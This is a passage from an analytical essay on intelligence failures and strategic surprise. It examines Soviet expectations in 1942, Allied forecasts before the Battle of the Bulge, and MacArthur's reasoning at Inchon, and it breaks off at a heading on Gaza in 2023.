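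In its argument about the Caucasus, the General Staff reasoned as professional soldiers and assumed that the Germans would choose the most rational axis, the one where they could destroy the most Soviet troops. Hitler wanted to destroy the Red Army, but he also wanted oil, and he had only one army group fit for a large offensive. The German generals had stopped debating Moscow against the Caucasus and were choosing between the Caucasus and no major offensive at all.

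Stalin also weakened the south by attacking there. At the end of March the chief of the General Staff, Boris Shaposhnikov, advised him to stay on the defensive for a time and gather the main reserves west of Moscow, with some near Voronezh, a city on the Don between Moscow and Stalingrad. Stalin instead ordered offensives at Kharkov and in the Crimea. Both failed, and by late June the Southwestern Front had used up its few reserves.

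Even so, the Soviets had large forces in the south. By the end of June the two fronts covering Moscow held about 31 per cent of the divisions and 40 per cent of the tanks in the Soviet line, while the three southern fronts held 28 and 38 per cent. According to *Prelude To Summer*, another chapter of the US Army history, those southern fronts had 1.7 million troops, against perhaps a million Germans and 300,000 soldiers from Germany's allies. The error showed mainly in the reserve armies, which the Soviet high command, the Stavka, had placed chiefly to cover Moscow. The northernmost of the southern fronts, the Bryansk Front, had orders to watch the approaches from Orel towards Tula and Moscow and from the Kursk area towards Voronezh. Its staff thought an attack from Orel more likely, so its commander, Filipp Golikov, stationed a whole tank army on the road from Orel to Tula.

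### Operation Kreml

The German victory at Kharkov in May had put the Soviet southern armies on their guard, which made it more important for the Germans to draw attention elsewhere. They gave the task to Army Group Center, which was too weak for a real offensive but close enough to Moscow to worry Stalin. On 29 May its headquarters issued a top-secret directive announcing that the army command had ordered the attack on Moscow to resume as early as possible. The Germans called the operation Kreml, their word for Kremlin, and did not intend to carry it out.

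The staff built the deception out of the ordinary work of preparing an offensive:

- It distributed sealed packets of maps of the Moscow area down to regimental level, with instructions not to open them until 10 June.
- From that day army, corps and division staffs held planning conferences for an attack to be ready around 1 August, and only the chiefs of staff and branch heads knew that it was a sham.
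- The air force flew more reconnaissance over Moscow, and interrogators asked prisoners about the city's defences.
- Intelligence officers sent large numbers of agents towards Moscow, Tula and Kalinin.

Few of the agents the Germans had previously sent across the lines had reported back, so the planners could assume that Soviet counterintelligence caught most of them. The prisoner-of-war camps also held many Soviet informants. The Germans therefore did not need obvious leaks.

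Kreml was also credible because it copied the previous autumn's plan of attack. The front near Moscow had moved little since mid-November 1941. Second and Third Panzer Armies stood in roughly the same positions to the south-west and north-west of the city, and the directive gave them the same missions as before. *Prelude To Summer* even calls the premise of Kreml better strategy than the real plan.

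It is easier to strengthen a belief that an opponent already holds than to give the opponent a new one. Students of deception call this Magruder's principle, after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In 1862 he marched a small force back and forth in front of a much larger Union army, whose commander already believed that he was outnumbered. The principle implies that the deceiver knows what the opponent believes, but the German planners of 1942 did not know that Stalin expected an attack on Moscow. They chose the story that looked most plausible to them, and it happened to be the one he believed.

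Kreml's effect is hard to measure. Morozov thinks it undoubtedly had some influence on the Soviet assessment. Soviet official historians insisted that it failed and that their side had uncovered the German plans in time. Soviet intelligence had identified the southern offensive, but the reserves around Moscow suggest that Stalin did not accept its findings. He had formed his view by the end of March, two months before Kreml began, so the deception could at most have made it harder to abandon. On 18 June, when Soviet pilots had begun to see heavy traffic near Kursk, the Bryansk Front gave more weight to a General Staff report of fourteen German divisions massing near Yukhnov, on the Moscow side. Whether or not that report came from Kreml, it was the kind of evidence Kreml's planners hoped to produce.

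### The Reichel papers

On 19 June a German staff officer, Major Joachim Reichel, broke standing orders by carrying the plans for the first phase of Blau on a flight over the front in a light aircraft. The plane strayed across the line and came down about two and a half miles inside Soviet territory. A German patrol found it some hours later, with a bullet hole in the fuel tank and no papers. Fedor von Bock, who commanded Army Group South, wanted to attack before the Russians could use what they had learned.

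The Russians had the plans within a day. Semen Timoshenko, the commander of the Southwestern Front, sent copies to Golikov and telephoned Stalin on 20 June. Stalin told him to keep the capture secret, and added that the papers might be only part of the German plan and that similar plans might exist for other sectors. This caution was sensible, because a captured document can be genuine and still describe a secondary attack.

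On 22 June Golikov reported six or seven panzer and motorised divisions around Kursk, and two days later Soviet aircraft saw German columns moving south from Orel towards Kursk. Both reports fitted the captured plan. But on 26 June Stalin told Golikov that he did not find the plan plausible, and called it a "big trumped-up piece of work by the intelligence people". He ordered Golikov to attack towards Orel by 5 July. Golikov's staff finished drafting that operation between two and three in the morning on 28 June. A few hours later the Germans attacked from the Kursk area, as the captured plan had described.

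In Wohlstetter's terms, the Reichel papers were as strong a signal as a defender is likely to get. But they covered only the first phase, a thrust to Voronezh, so even a reader who trusted them completely could not tell from them whether the German tanks would turn south or north after reaching the Don. According to *Operation BLAU*, the next chapter of the US Army history, Vasilevskiy admitted in his memoirs that the Stavka expected them to turn north and encircle Moscow from the south-east. On 1 July the German high command encouraged this expectation by announcing an offensive "in the southern and central sectors".

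Stalin's misreading shaped the Soviet response. On 5 July Zhukov, who now commanded the forces in front of Moscow, attacked with three armies against Second Panzer Army near Orel, one of the decoys in Kreml. The Germans there had not expected the decoy to draw such a strong response, and held on with a good deal of luck. The next day the Soviet tank army from the Orel–Tula road counterattacked towards the German flank, too late to save Voronezh. By then the Southwestern Front was falling back in disorder, and the Stavka ordered the first strategic retreat of the war.

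Misplaced reserves were only part of the trouble. On 30 June Stalin reminded Golikov that he had more than a thousand tanks against at most five hundred German ones. But Golikov had little regular contact with two of his tank corps, and a third was running out of diesel. With better foresight the tanks would have been closer to Voronezh, but their commanders would still have lacked the experience to use them together.

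### Learning the last lesson too literally

In 1941 the General Staff expected the main attack in the north, but Stalin overruled it, and the Germans nearly reached Moscow. In 1942 he and his generals agreed that Moscow was the target. This suggests that he had learned from his mistake, although the evidence is indirect. His recorded arguments in 1942 concerned the German divisions opposite Moscow, and his memory of the previous autumn may have made those divisions look more threatening than they were.

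If so, he took the lesson too literally. The Germans headed for Moscow in 1941 because they expected a short war and believed the Red Army would stand and fight there. By 1942 the plan for a short war had failed, and they needed oil and grain to keep fighting. Stalin had reasoned in 1940 that Germany needed resources for a long war, which was wrong for 1941 but fitted 1942 well. A commander who had asked why the Germans chose Moscow in 1941 would have had reason to expect a different choice in 1942.

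Stalin's choice to guard Moscow can be defended on better grounds than his generals gave. A defender should consider how much it would lose in each sector as well as how likely an attack is there. Moscow was the centre of the Soviet government and railways, and the Germans were close to it. In the south the Red Army could give up hundreds of miles and still fight, as it did that summer. On this view, guarding Moscow was sensible even if the south was the more probable target. The argument justifies keeping reserves near the capital, but not spending the southern reserves at Kharkov or dismissing the Reichel papers when German columns were following the plans in them.

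Keeping reserves near Moscow also delayed the reinforcement of the south. On 12 July the Stavka created a new Stalingrad Front around three of its reserve armies, but one of them, the 64th, was still near Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, and had to travel to the Don. By then some Soviet officers had understood the German plan. Morozov describes how P. I. Bodin, a General Staff officer serving with the new front, recognised that the main German target was the Caucasus and that Stalingrad was secondary, and urged attacks on the German flank. Stalin seems never to have accepted this. His official biography, published in 1949, still described the Caucasus oil as a subsidiary objective and praised him for seeing that the Germans really meant to envelop Moscow from the east.

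## The Ardennes, 1944: Allied staffs expected a cautious German commander

On 16 December 1944 two German panzer armies attacked through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg, while a third army covered their southern flank. Hitler wanted them to cross the river Meuse, take the port of Antwerp and destroy the Allied forces to the north. Allied intelligence officers had spotted most of the units in the panzer armies days or weeks earlier. But like Stalin in 1942, they expected the main blow in the wrong place, thinking the German tanks would fight farther north, near the river Roer, and probably not until the Americans had crossed it.

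### A quiet sector

In early December the American First and Ninth Armies were fighting toward the Roer, on the way to Cologne and the Ruhr, Germany's chief industrial region. South of the Ardennes, George Patton's Third Army was preparing another offensive on the Saar. VIII Corps, under Major General Troy Middleton, held most of the ground in between, with orders to rest, train and watch the enemy.

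Hugh Cole, in the US Army's official history of the battle (online as the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*), puts VIII Corps at 68,822 officers and men on the morning of the attack. Its three infantry divisions held about 85 miles, roughly three times what American doctrine prescribed for a force that size. Two of them had recently suffered some 9,000 battle casualties in the Hürtgen Forest. The third, the 106th, had just come from the United States and took over its positions four days before the attack.

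The Germans had planned for 38 divisions but cut the number to about 30 by early December. The History Reader's *December 16, 1944* counts 28, twelve of them panzer. Ten divisions gathered opposite Middleton's corps, which identified four of them before the attack. Twelve more gathered opposite its northern neighbour, the 99th Infantry Division, which identified three.

### What the staffs forecast

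The Allied staffs worried most about Germany's armoured reserve, the Sixth Panzer Army. They disagreed about where it was, but none of them settled on the Ardennes as the place where it would attack. In *The Winter Counteroffensives*, a chapter of the official history of Eisenhower's headquarters, the historian Forrest Pogue compared the estimates they had issued:

| Headquarters | Forecast in the days before the attack |
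|---|---|
| 21 Army Group (Montgomery, in the north) | The panzer divisions would stay near Cologne and Bonn until the Allies were well beyond the Roer |
| 12th Army Group (Bradley, commanding most of the American armies) | A co-ordinated counterattack after the Americans crossed the Roer |
| First Army (Hodges, including VIII Corps) | An all-out counterattack after the crossing, and possibly a limited attack around Christmas |
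| VIII Corps (Middleton, in the Ardennes) | The Germans wanted the sector to stay quiet |
| Third Army (Patton, south of the Ardennes) | An attack by the Sixth Panzer Army between Aachen and Düren |

First Army's estimate of 10 December is the most famous, because some later readers took it for an accurate prediction. When he wrote it, Colonel B. A. Dickson, the army's intelligence chief, thought the Germans would stake everything on a counteroffensive. He noted that new prisoners had high morale and that panzer units had appeared near Bitburg, opposite Middleton. He also had a captured order asking for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect". But he expected the main attack between Roermond and Schleiden, a stretch of front that ended slightly north of the actual attack. Like his colleagues, he thought the Germans were sending new divisions to the Ardennes to gain experience before moving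 them elsewhere. On 15 December he reported that prisoners were talking of an attack between the 17th and the 25th, and he was on leave in Paris when it came the next morning.

Dickson later said that he had expected the attack by the 17th at the latest. In *The Ardennes Campaign*, a 1980 talk to American signals analysts, Pogue recalled asking him where, if so, he had been when it came. Dickson also brought Pogue charts of the German supply build-up opposite the Ardennes, but Pogue saw that they showed nearly as many important targets farther north, where no attack took place.

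In the final weeks before the attack, Major General Kenneth Strong, Eisenhower's British intelligence chief, grew worried about German movements towards the Ardennes and towards Strasbourg, and gave Eisenhower and Bradley some warning. Strasbourg is more than a hundred miles from the northern Ardennes, so the commanders still had to choose which area to reinforce. On 14 December Eisenhower was focused on a third area, the German foothold around Colmar in Alsace.

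Patton's intelligence chief, Colonel Oscar Koch, arguably came closest to being right. On 9 December he briefed Patton on a threat to the north of Third Army, and Patton ordered outline planning to meet it while his own offensive went ahead, according to the U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944*. But in its written estimate four days later, Third Army still predicted that the Sixth Panzer Army would attack between Aachen and Düren, well north of the Ardennes. Koch probably recognised that the Germans could attack the thinly held sector but was not convinced that they would.

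### Whose decision it was

The forecasts relied heavily on the reputation of Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who had returned to command in the west in September. Allied officers admired the stubborn defence that followed. They expected him to conserve his scarce reserves, counterattack at the right moment and then fall back to the Rhine for the main defensive battle. Dickson wrote that Rundstedt "obviously is conducting military operations without the benefit of intuition", presumably a dig at Hitler.

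Hitler had conceived the attack himself in September, and the armed forces' operations staff under Alfred Jodl planned it. Rundstedt did not receive the formal plan until 1 November. He and Field Marshal Walter Model, whose army group was to carry out the attack, thought the Ardennes a suitable place for it but doubted that their forces could get more than halfway to Antwerp. They proposed a smaller operation to cut off the Allied troops around Aachen. Model was still arguing for it on 10 or 11 December, but Hitler refused. According to Hull, a popular historian, Heinz Guderian warned Hitler in September that the Soviet army was about to attack in overwhelming strength, and Jodl raised the danger of Allied air power. The Allies expected a limited German attack around Aachen, which was closer to what the German field marshals wanted than to what Hitler ordered.

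Cole concluded that the Americans and British "had looked in a mirror for the enemy" and seen their own intentions. Pogue found the same habit in the intelligence reports, whose writers reasoned that they would not attack under such conditions and so the Germans would not either. Montgomery's intelligence chief, an Oxford historian, wrote that if Hitler were still running the war, the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas. He then dismissed the possibility because he believed that Rundstedt, a cautious commander, was in charge. His next report began "How wrong I was". He had judged both men correctly, but Hitler was making the decision.

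Kam's *Surprise Attack* helps to explain why such mistakes are common. It compares eleven attacks, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in 1940 to the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. To forecast an attack, an analyst has to work out the enemy's aims, its estimate of each side's strength and the risks it will accept. Reports of troop movements seldom reveal any of this, so analysts fall back on a general concept of the enemy. The enemy's willingness to take risks is especially hard to judge because it depends on what the enemy expects to happen if it does nothing. A defender who sees the dangers of attacking may not see why the enemy thinks waiting is worse.

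In 1944 even a well-placed spy, such as one on the staff of a German division, might have confirmed the Allies' mistaken forecast. At Rundstedt's and Model's headquarters, only the two commanders and four officers on each staff took part in the early planning, under threat of death if they talked. Until the last hours, most German field commanders believed that the reserves were there to defend the Ruhr and the Palatinate, the region west of the Rhine that Patton was threatening. Some thought the high command foolish for not using them.

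### Deception and radio silence

The German cover story was that Hitler was gathering a force near Cologne to counterattack if the Americans broke through to the Rhine. Four of the Sixth Panzer Army's armoured divisions assembled there, moving partly in daylight, and the Germans added anti-aircraft guns, radio traffic and an imaginary Twenty-Fifth Army of ten divisions. In the Eifel, the wooded hills on the German side of the Ardennes, troops moved at night and hid in forests and villages. Most of the armour near Cologne was to slip south at the last moment. Cole thinks it impossible to say how much the story deceived the Allies, since they already expected the Germans to defend the road to the Ruhr. Operation Kreml in 1942 had also encouraged a belief that the other side already held.

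The lack of intercepted messages strengthened this expectation. Since the summer, Allied staffs had grown used to learning German plans from Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted German radio traffic. Before the Ardennes the Germans imposed strict radio silence, so Ultra gave no clear sign of an attack. Pogue argued that many officers took this as evidence that there would be none, much as Kimmel's intelligence officer had taken the Japanese carriers' silence to mean that they were in port. They found other explanations for the signs they did see. When the Germans issued strict orders to save petrol, Allied analysts concluded that they were running out, but they were saving it for the offensive. According to War Room, First Army's Ultra representative, Adolph Rosengarten, later wrote that clues from open sources "were not heeded as no clues came from Ultra".

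In the second week of November, according to a blog post by johnshaplin (2019), a hidden microphone in a British prisoner-of-war camp picked up a captured German general, Eberbach, repeating news of a coming western offensive by 46 divisions. Allied pilots saw hospital trains west of the Rhine and flatcars loaded with Tiger tanks. Analysts assumed the tanks were going to the Roer, although a branch of the same railway led south to the Eifel. First Army's reconnaissance group flew only three of its 71 missions between 10 and 15 December directly opposite VIII Corps, because requests from the Roer and the Saar had priority.

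Cole counted seven warning signs in the VIII Corps sector from 13 to 15 December. They included a woman's report that the woods near Bitburg were full of German equipment and statements by four prisoners that a big attack was coming. Three of the prisoners seemed to be repeating rumours that German soldiers often heard, and interrogators thought the fourth, who was on morphine, needed further questioning. Only one sign, a report of heavy traffic, reached the briefing at Bradley's headquarters on the morning of the 16th, where his staff thought it confirmed a routine exchange of German divisions. Cole doubts that any commander could have justified a major redeployment on these reports alone.

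### Judging an attack unsound and judging it unlikely

In early November Eisenhower and Bradley had discussed a German offensive in the Ardennes and agreed that it would not be worthwhile for the Germans. Eisenhower set out their reasons in a letter to George Marshall the following January. They had expected Germany's newly raised troops to attack poorly, winter in the Ardennes to make it impossible to keep an army supplied, and Allied strength to stop the Germans before they reached any vital objective.

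Allied staffs underrated the German troops but were right about the outcome. The Germans planned to have part of their force across the Meuse by the end of the second day. Ten days into the attack, their leading tanks had outrun their supplies and were still short of the river, near Dinant, where American armour defeated them. Rundstedt claimed after the war that he had known by the third day that he could not reach his objectives.

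Allied staffs judged a German attack unsound and wrongly concluded that the Germans would not make it. That would follow if the enemy agreed that the attack would fail and had a better option. Rundstedt largely met both conditions, since he wanted to preserve his troops and hoped for the best peace available, but Hitler did not. If Hitler gave the attack one chance in twenty of forcing the Allies to negotiate, those odds would be terrible for a general who could use the same divisions to defend the Rhine, but they might still be better than waiting for a ruler who expected to lose everything if the war took its course. After the war even Jodl and Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, maintained that Germany had needed to do something in late 1944 to prevent a breakthrough to Cologne. Analysts faced a similar problem with the Russian drive on Kyiv in 2022.

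According to RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017), the Allies thought a serious German threat was unlikely in bad weather because the roads were so poor. But Hitler's planners chose the date because they expected bad weather to keep Allied aircraft on the ground.

Pogue's remedy was the traditional one of having intelligence officers report what an enemy can do and not guess what it is thinking. This would have helped at corps level, where comparing the German reserve with Middleton's front would have caused alarm whatever Rundstedt's temperament. But it would not have told Bradley which sector to reinforce. Dickson's estimate did list German capabilities, including a concentrated counterattack at a place and time of the enemy's choosing, but that could have meant the Ardennes or any other part of the front.

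### Bradley's calculated risk

Bradley later described the weak Ardennes front as a calculated risk, and he had a reasonable case. The Allies could not be strong everywhere between Switzerland and the North Sea. The best routes into Germany lay on either side of the Ardennes, and the troops for an offensive had to come from somewhere. Middleton had told his superiors about the danger, and Eisenhower had remarked that the thin line risked "a nasty little Kasserine", a reference to an American defeat in Tunisia in 1943. Bradley wrote that only "an unequivocal indication of impending attack" there would have made him abandon his winter offensive, and that he had received none.

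Bradley knowingly accepted a weak sector, but he had not allowed for an attack of this size. In November he had told Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, that he would welcome a counterattack, because Germans were easier to kill outside their defences. When Smith reminded him of this on 16 December, Bradley answered, "I'll be damned if I wanted one this big." The Allied staffs had also seen no sign that the Germans opposite VIII Corps outnumbered it. A commander can sensibly leave a sector thin against a small attack and still badly misjudge the risk if the enemy brings two panzer armies.

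Two decisions that month also suggest that the commanders gave little thought to the Ardennes. Middleton had orders to simulate the arrival of extra American units to draw German divisions to his front. Anyone who feared an attack there would probably not have ordered this. On 13 December First Army took an armoured combat command, a force of tanks and infantry, from Middleton's reserve and sent it north to support the attack on the Roer dams. Even without being sure that the Germans were coming, Bradley could have left that force with Middleton or prepared plans for a retreat while continuing his offensive.

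### How quickly the reserves moved

The Allies recovered because their reserves could reach the threatened roads before the Germans got through. On the afternoon of 16 December, before they knew the scale of the attack, Eisenhower and Bradley ordered two armoured divisions into the Ardennes, one from the north and one from the south. The next day Eisenhower's headquarters alerted its only reserve on the Continent, two airborne divisions refitting near Reims. One of them, the 101st, went to Bastogne, where several main roads met, and joined part of an armoured division there. Montgomery moved a British corps to guard the Meuse.

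Patton received orders on 19 December to turn most of Third Army north. Two days later he was attacking towards Bastogne with troops he had moved fifty to seventy miles from the fighting on the Saar, and his tanks reached the town on the 26th. The U.S. Army credits the planning that followed Koch's briefing for the speed of the move, which suggests that a warning can be useful even when a commander gives it only limited attention.

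The outnumbered troops on the original front gained the time the reserves needed. American infantry held Elsenborn ridge, on the northern edge of the attack, against the Sixth Panzer Army. The road junction at St. Vith held out three times as long as the Germans had expected, and Bastogne, another junction, which they had planned to take on the second day, never fell. When the fog lifted on 23 December, Allied aircraft began to supply Bastogne and attack the German columns.

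The Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties, by Pogue's estimate, and the attack set back the Allied timetable for ending the war by four to six weeks. Most of the divisions that stopped the Germans had been stationed elsewhere on the assumption that the Ardennes was safe. The Allies could correct this mistake because they had plenty of vehicles and fuel, and the Germans had too little fuel to exploit the gap before help arrived.

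## Inchon, 1950: a landing site chosen because it looked impracticable

In 1944, Allied staffs did not expect a German attack through the Ardennes because they judged that it would be a mistake. In 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, counted on his enemy to reason the same way. North Korea had invaded the South in June, and by August its army had driven the American and South Korean forces into the Pusan Perimeter, a pocket in the south-east corner of the peninsula. MacArthur proposed to land far behind that army at Inchon, Seoul's port on the west coast. The admirals and Marine generals who would have to carry out the landing thought Inchon was a very poor site.

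### The site and the alternatives

MacArthur did not pick Inchon for its difficulty. The US Army's official historian of the campaign, Appleman, in *The Breakthrough at Inchon*, gives one paramount reason for the choice. Inchon was the closest landing place to Seoul, eighteen miles inland, where the roads and railways that supplied the North Korean army met. The official histories also describe these obstacles:

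| Obstacle | Size | Effect on a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Tide | A range of up to 31 feet, occasionally 33 | Small landing craft needed 23 feet of water to cross the mud, and some tank landing ships needed 29 |
| Mud flats | Up to three miles wide at low tide, too soft to walk on | Troops ashore would wait about twelve hours for the next boats |
| Channel | Some 50 miles long, 36 to 60 feet deep, narrow and winding | The larger ships had to come in by daylight |
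| Sea walls | 12 to 16 feet high | Marines needed ladders to get out of their boats |
| Wolmi-do | A fortified island 335 feet high, joined to the city by a causeway | Marines had to capture it on the morning tide, eleven hours before the main landing |

Each restriction made the others worse. The tide rose high enough for the tank landing ships on only three or four days a month. After mid-September the next chance was 11 October, when the seas off Inchon are usually rough. On 15 September the evening high tide came 27 minutes after sunset, so the marines would have to land before the water reached the top of the seawalls to have any daylight for fighting their way into a city of 250,000 people. To supply them overnight, the Navy planned to leave eight ships full of ammunition and fuel stranded on the mud, and hoped that six would survive. The Marine Corps Association's *Operation CHROMITE*,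 a copy of the Army's official account of the planning, says that mines in the channel would have made the approach virtually impossible.

Other sites were easier. General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, and Admiral Forrest Sherman, the chief of naval operations, preferred Kunsan, a port about 100 miles south of Inchon. Rear Admiral James Doyle, who was to put the troops ashore, favoured Posung-myon, twenty or thirty miles south of Inchon, where Navy divers had found better beaches, usable on any day. MacArthur's staff replied that the roads inland from there could not carry heavy vehicles.

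Some of MacArthur's own planners had also looked elsewhere. One recalled in American Heritage that he and two colleagues had each proposed a landing near the front line, with the boldest proposal about twenty miles behind it. MacArthur drew an arrow through Inchon with a marking pen. Edward Rowny, who gave a similar account, said the planners had briefly considered Inchon but rejected it, partly because it was so close to Seoul. They presumably expected the North Koreans to protect the approaches to the city.

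### MacArthur's argument

Collins and Sherman flew to Tokyo in August to find out what MacArthur intended. On the 23rd he listened to more than an hour of naval objections. Doyle finished by saying that the operation was not impossible, but he did not recommend it. MacArthur then spoke for about 45 minutes.

Most of MacArthur's case for Inchon concerned supply. The North Koreans had sent nearly all their troops to Pusan, had no trained reserves, and depended on a supply line that an army in Seoul could cut. A landing at Kunsan would leave that line open and lead to a winter campaign. In his own later account, The American Spectator's *MacArthur Reminisces About Inchon*, he answered the naval officers by saying that the "impracticabilities involved will tend to ensure for me the element of surprise". He compared himself to General James Wolfe, who captured Quebec in 1759 by an approach that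 the French commander Montcalm had thought impossible. According to RealClearHistory's *Inchon* (2020), he granted that the obstacles were "substantial and pertinent" but said they were "not insuperable".

MacArthur published his memoirs fourteen years after the landing succeeded, so he may have polished the wording. The Marine Corps Association's account says that he left out the hazards altogether. But Appleman, who relied largely on letters that officers at the conference wrote in the early 1950s, also reports him arguing that the North Koreans thought an Inchon landing impossible and would therefore be surprised. MacArthur probably did make the argument that afternoon, perhaps in plainer words.

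None of these accounts shows MacArthur offering evidence of what North Korean commanders believed. He inferred their views from the reaction of his own naval officers. Such mirror-imaging usually misleads defenders, but MacArthur used it to plan an attack. His guess was reasonable, since tides and sea walls look much the same to any professional.

On 28 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed, with conditions, to the Inchon landing. On 7 September, after a new North Korean offensive at Pusan, they asked MacArthur to reconsider, because they had almost no troops left to send him if the landing failed. He answered that its chance of success was excellent, and they gave their final approval on the 8th, a week before the landing. U.S. Naval Institute's *Operation Chromite* (2010) describes Inchon as appealing to almost no one in the chain of command except MacArthur. That is a little too strong,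 since the senior members of his staff supported him.

### The garrison and the landing

About 2,000 North Koreans from a new and poorly trained marine regiment defended Inchon. American intelligence had estimated 1,800 to 2,500. The invasion force, X Corps, had nearly 70,000 troops in some 230 ships, including about 25,000 in the 1st Marine Division, which made the assault. Almost all of North Korea's combat troops were some 140 miles away around the Pusan Perimeter, where they had begun their last major offensive on 1 September.

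A battalion of marines landed on Wolmi-do at 6:33 on the morning of 15 September. It secured the island by 8:00, with 17 men wounded. Then the tide went out, and the battalion waited alone until two regiments crossed the sea walls into the city at about 5:30 p.m. About twenty marines died that day. The fighting for Seoul was much harder and lasted until late September.

The North Koreans had some warning. The marines' arrival was common knowledge in Japan, where there was no censorship. On 10 September American pilots dropped 95,000 pounds of napalm on Wolmi-do, an island that had little importance except for a landing at Inchon. On the 13th, as destroyers shelled the island, the Americans intercepted a North Korean message reporting "every indication that the enemy will perform a landing".

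By then the North Koreans had little time to respond, and some of their troops were facing the wrong way. In August, South Korean sailors had captured Yonghung-do, an island fifteen miles below Inchon, and part of the garrison had moved south to guard against a landing from there. On the day the marines landed at Inchon, a North Korean force landed on Yonghung-do to retake it. The force left in a hurry the next day, according to the official naval history, Naval History and Heritage Command's *Back to the Parallel*.

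The Americans had also encouraged the North Koreans to look towards Kunsan. Officers gave the marines at Pusan a half-public lecture on its coastal waters, and aircraft attacked the area. The naval history credits most of the deception to MacArthur's insistence on "so improbable an objective", and cites as evidence the mines that North Korea had begun to lay with Soviet help. Most of those laid south of the 38th parallel, the old border, were off Mokpo, Kunsan and Chumunjin. MacArthur's staff had drawn up alternative plans for landings at Kunsan and near Chumunjin, so the North Koreans seem to have ranked the sites much as his more cautious colleagues did. But they had also detected an American survey of Kunsan's beaches, which gave them a reason to mine the area that was unrelated to Inchon's tides.

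### The forecast in Beijing

At least one outsider reportedly worked out where MacArthur would land. Lei Yingfu was an officer on the Chinese General Staff and military secretary to Premier Zhou Enlai. By his own later account, he concluded in late August that the Americans were preparing to land behind the North Korean army, most likely at Inchon. He reportedly reasoned from both sides' forces and MacArthur's habits, not from the height of the sea walls. The Americans were holding on at Pusan but keeping divisions back in Japan, MacArthur had made his name in the Pacific by landing behind Japanese positions, and North Korea had left its rear almost empty.

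Lei's account appeared decades after the landing, so hindsight may have made it neater. But Chinese leaders seem to have worried about American intervention early on. The Korea Times (2008), drawing on the historian Shen Zhihua, says they never forgot the danger, even while North Korean tanks were advancing south with little apparent opposition.

It is less clear what Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, was told. Lei recalled that Mao Zedong ordered his staff to pass the forecast to the North Koreans and the Soviet Union, and some later accounts have Mao warning a North Korean envoy in person. This evidence is mainly recollections by people who had reason to want credit for being right. The North Koreans' actions fit a general fear of landings better than a specific warning about Inchon. They mined several ports, but according to the naval history their effort at Inchon was "too little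 and too late".

Kim might have believed a warning and still not acted on it. He was trying to drive the Americans into the sea before their reinforcements arrived, and pulling divisions back to Seoul would have meant giving that up. American aircraft had also wrecked so many bridges and roads that moving an army north quickly was very difficult. The empty rear that made the Inchon landing possible may therefore have come more from a gamble on winning at Pusan first than from a belief that nobody could land there.

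### Handel's paradox of risk

MacArthur's argument anticipated Handel's paradox, in which a defender makes a dangerous approach safer for the attacker by leaving it unguarded. In a 1977 article, which Wirtz quotes in Military Strategy Magazine, Handel concluded that "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes". For example, if a defender thinks a landing is too risky for an enemy to attempt and so leaves the garrison unprepared, the landing's chance of failure might fall from 60 percent to 10 percent.

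Surprise removes only the part of the risk that comes from the defender. Handel's sentence therefore can't be literally true, because it implies that the most dangerous plan is the safest. In the example, one landing in ten fails even if the garrison is asleep. At Inchon this remaining risk included the currents, the mud and the weather. A typhoon damaged ships at Kobe while the marines were loading, and a second one headed for the fleet's route. Vice Admiral Arthur Struble, who commanded the operation, could not wait for it to pass without missing the tide, so he sent the transports out of Kobe a day early, and the storm turned away.

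The paradox also works only while the defender keeps discounting the route. The North Koreans stopped discounting Inchon at least two days before the landing, and the plan survived because they could do little in the time left. They had a division at Seoul, about to leave for the Pusan front, but did not order it to retake Inchon until the marines were ashore. Earlier orders could have put it behind the sea walls. The Americans had also not prepared for mines. On 13 September their destroyers found a string of them in the approaches, visible only because the tide was low, and the minesweepers were two days behind. Struble thought that his ships could push through simple contact mines but was less sure about more modern types. If the defender knows Handel's paradox as well as the attacker does, a route's bad reputation no longer protects an attacker who takes it, and how often to take it becomes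 a problem for game theory.

Landings at difficult sites have also failed disastrously. According to the naval history, the last comparable attempt to land in the middle of a town, the raid on Dieppe in August 1942, had not inspired confidence. The Allies sent about 5,000 Canadians and some British commandos against the French port without a heavy bombardment, hoping for surprise. German troops on the headlands were ready, partly because the moon and tides that week favoured a landing. Many of the tanks stuck on the shingle or could not get past the sea front, and more than 3,300 Canadians were killed, wounded or captured. If the Germans had dismissed a frontal attack on a port as absurd, Dieppe might now be cited alongside Inchon as an example of the paradox.

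The comparison also shows how much force contributed to the success at Inchon. MacArthur had two days of shelling by cruisers and destroyers, aircraft from several carriers, and more than ten marines for every defender in the city. Although hard pressed on land, he had overwhelming superiority at sea and in the air, so he does not fit Wirtz's picture of a weaker side gambling on surprise. Surprise probably saved many of his marines' lives, but with that much firepower he might have taken the port without it.

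### What a defender could have learned from the drawbacks

A North Korean officer could have drawn up the same list of drawbacks as Doyle and used it to predict how an attack would have to unfold. The tides limited any landing with heavy equipment to a few hours on a few days each month, and the officer could have looked up those days in a tide table. In 1941, by contrast, Martin and Bellinger had been unable to keep up their patrols around Hawaii because they had no way to know which days mattered.

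A defending officer could also have predicted the route. A large fleet had to come up a narrow channel, and its commander would need to take Wolmi-do before landing troops in the city. Guarding the route would have taken few troops. The National Museum of the U.S. Navy points out that the North Koreans could have placed coastal guns on the islands and easily mined the channel. Soviet mines had reached Inchon by train before American aircraft destroyed the bridges. The officer might then have asked which obstacles a determined enemy could overcome. The Americans had ladders made in Kobe to scale the sea walls, and they dealt with the falling tide by accepting that they might lose a few old ships.

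A defender using this method has to repeat it for every port on two long coasts, and it cannot stop the attacker from landing somewhere else. The Joint Chiefs' message of 28 August accepted a landing at Inchon if its defences proved ineffective, and otherwise at a suitable beach further south. From 1 September Lieutenant Eugene Clark, an American naval officer, was on Yonghung-do, sending local people into Inchon to report on its troops and fortifications. He would probably have noticed a North Korean division moving into the city, and the marines might then have landed at Kunsan or Posung-myon. Mines in the channel would have been harder for him to detect, and the Americans might not have found them until the fleet arrived, with little time before the tide turned.

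## The Gaza border, 2023: Israel expected rockets, tunnels and small raids

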